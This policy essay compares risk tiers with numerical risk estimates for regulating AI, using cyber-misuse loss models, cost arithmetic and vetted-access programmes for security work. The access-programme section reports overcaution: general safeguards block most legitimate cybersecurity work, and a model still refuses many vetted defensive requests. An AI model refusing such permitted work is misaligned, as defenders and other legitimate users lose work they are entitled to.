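Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. One covers organised criminals who steal and encrypt the files of small and medium-sized companies, then demand a ransom. It has four inputs, shown here with the researchers' best estimates for attacks without significant help from AI:

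- 10 criminal groups
- 200 attacks per group each year
- a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds
- about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack.

Multiplying the inputs gives a loss of about $102 million a year. The researchers then estimated how each input would change if the criminals used the best AI of late 2025, judging its abilities by two cybersecurity benchmarks. They drew 100,000 random combinations of the estimates. The most likely annual loss was $103 million, but the 5th and 95th percentiles were $8.8 million and $1.75 billion.

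The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom. Even if each tier spanned a hundredfold difference in risk, the range would always cross at least one cut-point, so the model's estimate could not place the threat in a single tier. The possible losses are so lopsided that their average is well above the most likely value, so the similar figures of $102 million and $103 million do not show that AI makes no difference.

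The range also depends on who makes the estimates. Language models playing the part of experts produced the figures for the scenario with AI. Nine human experts who assessed the same scenario expected much larger increases, some more than ten times as large. One expert's estimate for one input was only a third of the level without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that level. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts pinpoint their disagreements.

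A rough estimate can still be enough to show that a risk exceeds a benchmark. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They compared this with a $1 billion benchmark taken from a California law. Their estimate is proportional to the current cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm would be about $14 billion to $136 billion a year, still far above the benchmark.

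For access limited to vetted customers, the answer depended on the assumptions, many of which were the researchers' own judgements, including how much harm vetting prevents. They also counted no benefit from defenders' use of AI, although they calculated that about $18 billion in added harm would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from simpler attacks. When they applied the method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a number.

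### What numbers add

A numerical risk estimate lets people compare safeguards. If a kidney test would cut a dose adviser's expected injuries from 0.3 to 0.1 a year and a second nurse would cut them to 0.2, the hospital can see which to pay for first. The system would probably be in the same tier in all three cases. A continuous scale also keeps small differences small, so uses with risks of 0.09 and 0.11 are rated as similar, even though a tier boundary could put them in different categories.

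Numerical estimates are also easy to update. An assessor might start by assuming one injury per 1,000 recommendations, and give that assumption as much weight as data from 1,000 actual recommendations. After 4,000 recommendations without an injury, the estimate falls to 1 in 5,000. With three injuries, it would be 4 in 5,000. Nuclear engineers have revised their figures this way for decades. Siu and colleagues note that early expert estimates of how often something would disturb a plant turned out too high.

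A range can also show how uncertain the assessor is, which the label "high-risk" does not. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of reporting a 25% to 50% chance of inaccurate information instead of a 40% chance.

A numerical risk estimate can look more reliable than the evidence behind it. Siu and colleagues note that the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) are uncertain by orders of magnitude, even when published with several significant digits. The problem is greater for AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that many AI risks have no precedent, so early models must rely heavily on expert judgement. Nuclear regulators also rely on experts, but they can check some of the estimates against records of real pumps and generators. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced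 AI Risk Management* points out that cyber attackers adapt so quickly that models based on past data soon become obsolete.

Publishing a range for a risk score helps only if the range includes the main sources of uncertainty. For risks to rights, there may be no meaningful range because it is unclear what to measure. A provider that reports its own score also has a reason to keep it low, just as a bank does when it estimates its own borrowers' default rates.

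Numerical risk estimates are therefore best justified where harms are frequent and countable. A hospital could measure how often a tool recommends the wrong dose, and a retailer how often its ranking tool puts good job applicants in the bottom half. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a risk model is more useful for finding the weakest assumption than for its final estimate.

### A duty still needs a threshold

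Some duties can vary smoothly with risk. A hospital could check more of an AI system's recommendations as the expected number of injuries rises, and an insurer could charge a higher premium. But a regulator either allows a product on the market or doesn't, so it needs a threshold even if it measures risk on a continuous scale.

Regulators can use numbers to help justify where they put the cut-point. Gasiola and colleagues want them to weigh expected risk alongside a system's benefits, how much a rule would reduce the risk and what the rule would cost. If a safeguard costs €50,000 a year and halves the harm, it is worth requiring once the expected harm exceeds €100,000 a year. Requiring it when the expected harm is €90,000, or omitting it at €110,000, would mean a net loss of only €5,000 a year.

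The regulator must also decide which number to compare with the cut-point. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose core damage frequency has a 90% chance of lying between 1 and 100 in a million a year. The most likely value is 1.4 in a million, but the average is 27 in a million because the highest possible values raise it. With a cut-point of 10 in a million, the plant would pass on the most likely value and fail on the average. The NRC considered using both the average and the 90th percentile for changes to a plant's licence, and settled on the average.

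Nuclear regulators also turn numerical risk estimates back into categories. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to label inspection findings green, white, yellow or red. For licence changes, however, the NRC deliberately blurs the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and does not decide on the numbers alone. This lets its staff correct for what the model leaves out, but makes its decisions somewhat less predictable.

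Anterola and colleagues also ended up with a yes-or-no threshold for AI. They propose extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success always meets that condition, so the chance of crossing the threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance, and this difference is a strong reason to do so.

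## When tiers are worth keeping, and how to add context to them

Assessing each use of an AI system separately matches duties to risks better than assigning the whole system a single tier, but the assessments cost money. If the uses are similar or the safeguards are cheap, the better match may not be worth the cost.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which specify in advance what the law requires, and standards, which get much of their content later, when a court or regulator applies them to what someone did. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives the examples of a ban on driving faster than 25 miles per hour, which is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed in bad weather, which is a standard. For AI, "software that ranks job applicants is high-risk" is a rule, and "take reasonable care when AI affects someone's livelihood" is a standard.

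*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Rules usually cost more to create, because the legislator has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to apply, because each firm has to predict what a court would decide. Suppose a list of high-risk uses costs a regulator €500,000 to draw up and each firm €200 to consult, while a one-sentence standard costs €50,000 to write and each firm €2,000 in legal advice. The list is cheaper overall once more than 250 firms need an answer. With 1,000 firms, the list costs €700,000 in total and the standard costs about €2 million.

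Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can cheaply find out what it requires before they act. A court may rule two years later that a retailer was careless with the tool it used to rank job applicants, but by then the applicants have already missed out on the jobs.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This standard takes context into account, but it is hard to apply in advance. For example, a hospital would have to guess whether a court will compare its dose adviser with a pharmacist or with a tired nurse on a night shift. The paper accepts that the standard creates uncertainty for developers and users, and says regulators could set minimum scores where performance is measurable, as it is when analyzing medical scans.

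Fixed rules also let outsiders check a classification. A rejected applicant's lawyer can read a ranking tool's manual and see that its purpose is on the EU's list. To check a scenario-based assessment, the lawyer would need to know how many low-ranked applications the recruiter read. But a rule has this advantage only if it depends on facts outsiders can see. New York's hiring law lacks it because the law depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's output.

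A list also binds officials, so an authority can't let its opinion of a company decide whether to impose high-risk duties on an advertising agency's slogan-writing tool or excuse a retailer's ranking tool from them. Under a standard, both companies would depend more on the official's judgement.

The rules don't have to be coarse. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when that detail is set. A law with 40 categories is still a rule if it defines them in advance. The AI Act already mixes rules and standards. Its lists are rules about who has duties, but some of those duties are standards, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise treats the right amount of detail as a separate choice for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards.

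### What separate treatment is worth

Suppose that, for the invented assistant that customers use 1,000,000 times a year, high-risk safeguards impose a burden of 0.05 units per use, in the same units as harm, and prevent 80% of the expected harm. They are worth having for any use with a risk above 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0625 units. Ranking applicants (1 unit) and advising on doses (10 units) are far above this threshold, and drafting slogans (0.0001 units) is far below it.

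If the whole assistant is labelled high-risk, the safeguards prevent 0.8 × 29,098 ≈ 23,300 units of harm and cost 50,000, for a net loss of about 26,700. A low-risk label prevents no harm and costs nothing, so its net value is zero. Applying the safeguards only to the 20,000 rankings and doses prevents 23,200 units of harm and costs 1,000, for a net gain of 22,200.

The low label is therefore the better of the two single labels, and separate treatment is worthwhile only if assessing the uses costs less than 22,200 units a year. These totals don't reflect who bears the expense and who bears the harm. Under the low label, the company avoids 50,000 units of expense, while applicants and patients bear almost all of the 29,098 units of harm. A legislator could reasonably give more weight to the applicants' and patients' losses.

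The result also depends on the mix of uses. The last column shows the most that anyone should pay for separate assessments.

| Drafting / ranking / dosing | All high | All low | Treated separately | Value of separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1.9% / 0.1% | −26,722 | 0 | 22,200 | 22,200 |
| 97.1% / 1.9% / 1% | 45,278 | 0 | 93,750 | 48,472 |
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 1,390,008 | 0 | 1,395,000 | 4,992 |
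| 99.99% / 0.01% / 0% | −49,840 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Nearly every use in the third row needs safeguards, so labeling them all high-risk wastes little money. In the fourth row, hardly any use needs safeguards, and a low-risk label for all of them gives up little benefit. Separating risky uses from safe ones is always worth the smaller of two amounts: the net benefit of safeguarding the risky uses, and the money wasted by safeguarding the safe ones. A single label is better when either amount is smaller than the cost of assessment.

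A single label also works better when safeguards are light. If they reduce the benefit of each use by 0.001 units instead of 0.05, labelling every use in the first row high-risk gains about 22,300 units, and treating the uses separately gains only about 900 more. It therefore makes sense to apply light duties, such as keeping logs, to a whole product and reserve burdensome ones for particular uses.

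Scale matters because an assessment costs about the same however often people use the product. A shop with 1,000 uses a year and the original mix would gain only about 22 units from separate treatment, less than the cost of a morning's work. A thousand such shops would together gain 22,200, so a regulator could justify spending that much on one assessment for all of them, such as a published list of high-risk uses.

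Assessments can also be wrong. If the assessor overlooks dose advice, the gain falls from 22,200 to 14,250, and patients bear the loss.

### One tier per use

The simplest way to add context is to give each use its own tier, as the AI Act tries to do through a system's intended purpose. Whoever assigns the tier must know how people use the system. The deployer knows what its staff actually do with it, which may differ from the purpose the provider sells it for. As deployers, US federal agencies already label their own high-impact uses.

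Labels for uses fail when a use is hard to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives two examples from the AI Act. The Act lists systems for educational and vocational training institutions as high-risk, but it is unclear whether a company that trains its own staff with an AI agent counts as such an institution. In the second example, an agent that analyses leases may come close to evaluating evidence for a court if someone uses it in a lawsuit over the lease. The software and the lease would be the same, but the lease would now be evidence, and the provider may never learn of the change.

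A longer list could settle the training example. If each entry also gave the number of human checks, the list could distinguish a supervised ward from an unattended nursing home, but outsiders can't easily verify that number.

### A profile instead of a label

A system can also have several labels at once. The OECD (2022) describes AI systems used in specific contexts along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The hospital's dose adviser and the agency's slogan writer could have the same entry under "AI model" but differ on the other four dimensions.

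The OECD also identifies which people and organisations play an active part in each dimension. This matters because no single party could fill in the whole profile. The developer can describe the model but would have to guess at the entries about patients. The hospital can fill those in and describe what happens to the output.

A profile doesn't determine duties by itself, but a regulator could attach duties to its separate entries. Sensitive data could require privacy protection, for example, and unreviewed output could require a human check. OpenAI's separate ratings for biology and cybersecurity work roughly this way. But if an official adds up the five entries to get one answer, the scheme returns to a single label and again needs an aggregation rule.

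Profiles also take effort, which led many people in the OECD's survey to give up. A profile therefore probably suits a hospital with a risk department better than it suits a shop.

### A cheap screen before a full assessment

A screen can sort the easy cases quickly and leave the doubtful ones for a full assessment. It needs a short, accurate description of each use, which the provider can usually supply. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's count of German startups shows how this could work. Its tool collected eight details about each use, including the sector, the type of user, the degree of autonomy and the effect on individuals. Each of the five language models that voted on the tier could also flag what information was missing, which is especially useful in a screen because the assessor can then ask the provider for it.

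The institute's reviewers checked every result, so they didn't test whether a screen can safely reduce the work, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. The models labelled 197 of the 559 classifiable startups high-risk, and checking only those would have corrected 55 of the 58 errors the reviewers found. Adding the 69 startups that nobody could classify brings the number needing review to 266 of 628, or 42%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the reviewers may have missed errors among the other 362.

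The tool also settled tied votes in favour of the lower-risk category. That did little damage when people checked every result, but a tool used for screening should send ties to a person, because people may never review a system that it wrongly passes.

Suppose a full assessment costs 1,000 units, a screen costs 10, and the screen passes 65% of 1,000 products. Screening all of them and fully assessing the 350 that don't pass costs 360,000 units, which is 640,000 less than fully assessing them all. If wrongly passing a product forgoes a gain of 22,200 units, the screen saves more than it loses as long as it wrongly passes no more than 28 products.

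Better AI should make such assessments easier. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* reports legal scholars' suggestion that the distinction between rules and standards will disappear once algorithms can consider every circumstance of a case, but it expresses scepticism about letting algorithms decide guilt. In screening, algorithms can consider only recorded circumstances, and a provider's website rarely includes details such as who works the night shift.

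### Reclassification when the use changes

A tier can stay accurate if someone reviews it whenever the use changes. In the first row of the table, low is the better single label, but high becomes better if dose advice grows from 0.1% of uses to more than about 0.43%. The appliedAI Institute for Europe advises startups to classify their products early and to remember that later changes to a product or its setting can change its tier.

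The deployer usually learns first of a change in how a system is used, because it decides who uses the system and what they may do with it. Article 25 of the AI Act reflects this by giving a provider's duties to a company that starts using a product for a high-risk purpose. But a deployer may not notice a gradual change, and it has little reason to look for one that would bring it more duties.

Reviewing tiers on a fixed schedule is expensive. If each assessment of the invented assistant costs 5,000 units, four a year cost 20,000 and use up nearly all of the 22,200-unit gain, and monthly ones cost far more than they are worth. It is better to tie reviews to events that leave a record. For example, someone has to change an agent's permissions before it can approve invoices, and the company can require a new assessment before that change.

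ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act is a working example, because the European Commission could act on the user count OpenAI had reported. Many important changes leave no such record. For example, if a ward's pharmacist stops reviewing orders because of a staff shortage, the dose adviser's software will not show it.

### Access that depends on the user's role

AI companies have gone furthest with a different approach, keeping tiers but applying them to users. This suits cybersecurity because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and that it is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Vetted users can apply for fewer restrictions.

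Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes the three tiers, all of which give access to the same models:

- **Defense** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply.
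- **Red Team** adds authorised attacks on systems to test their security. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized** has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group of organisations authorised to test safety-critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government.

A single strict label would have blocked much of the work that defenders did in an earlier Anthropic programme. Organisations with early access to the models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal. The figure comes from a survey of some of the participants and doesn't show how many vulnerabilities they would have found without the models.

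OpenAI has a similar scheme with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced tasks, including offensive ones. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, reports how many of a set of sensitive requests each version completed:

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
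| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses many requests. The large increase came from a different model trained for security work. Changing a user's tier may therefore achieve little if the restriction is built into the model's training. The 2% was measured on requests for advanced tasks such as bypassing logins, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence.

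Verified access requires the AI company to check who the users are, where they work and what they have permission to test. The users and their employers have this information. OpenAI also uses vetting in biology. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May 2026, describes how the company opened a specialised model to selected developers and US government partners.

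Verifying a user's role does not rule out misuse. An honest company may employ a dishonest tester, or a thief may steal an account. One response is closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for fewer filters. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted by Poireault, argues that the controls that matter are in the user's own infrastructure, where a company can limit what an agent can reach.

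Vetting can also exclude people who should have access. A tester without an organisation can't join Anthropic's Red Team tier, however skilled or honest. And defenders may need access faster than a company can approve them. Goller says the staff who responded to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, couldn't use frontier models during the incident. He thinks Daybreak Blue fixes this gap.

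A similar scheme for medicine could give verified nurses detailed advice on doses and refer everyone else to a pharmacist. It would keep some dangerous answers from the public, but a nurse's licence doesn't show whether anyone else will check the dose.

### Who knows what

All of these designs depend on information that different parties hold. For the dose adviser, it divides roughly as follows.

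| Question | Model developer | Maker of the dose adviser | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave in tests? | Can test it in depth | Can test its answers | Seldom has the staff to test it |
| Has the model changed? | Knows | Knows if the developer says so | Often relies on the maker |
| What do nurses ask? | May see requests | Usually sees requests | Can find out |
| Who checks the doses? | Doesn't know | Knows the intended procedure | Knows the actual procedure |

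Developers that run a model on their own servers can still see some of the context in which it is used. Cybersecurity filters examine requests, and a similar filter could detect that a shop manager has pasted in 40 CVs and asked for a ranking, but not whether the manager then reads the rejected ones. Inspecting requests more closely would also reduce customers' privacy, and some businesses pay for arrangements that limit inspection. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see the requests made to copies that others run.

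A single hospital would need about 30 years to collect the 30,000 recommendations needed to test for rare injuries, but thirty such hospitals could do it in one year if they pooled their records. The maker of the dose adviser is well placed to organise this because it already deals with all of them. The hospitals would have to use the same version of the model and record injuries in the same way. Separate figures for supervised wards and unattended nursing homes would require about 30,000 recommendations from each setting.

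Developers also need to give information to the companies that build on their models. The appliedAI Institute for Europe expects that German startups' ability to meet the high-risk requirements will depend heavily on how much the developers of general-purpose models disclose. It advises startups to consider disclosure when they choose a model, but this helps only if at least one suitable developer offers the information. A small startup can't negotiate with a large AI company on equal terms, so a legal duty to disclose test results, known limits and model updates would probably achieve more.

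One way to combine the parties' knowledge is to set a default tier for each use and let evidence about the context change the duties within it. The developer would state the conditions in which it tested the model, much as a chip maker states its assumptions of use. The maker of the dose adviser would start with strict duties, and a hospital could replace some of them by documenting that a pharmacist reviews every order, as long as that remains true. A nursing home that supplied no evidence would keep the strict duties. This would give the party that knows the context a reason to disclose it. Full scenarios would be needed only where someone wants to depart from the default.

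The approach would still do little for the shop manager, who won't document anything. In that case, the safeguards have to be in the assistant, which could recognise the pasted CVs, warn that rankings can be unfair and suggest that the manager read some of the applications it ranked lowest.
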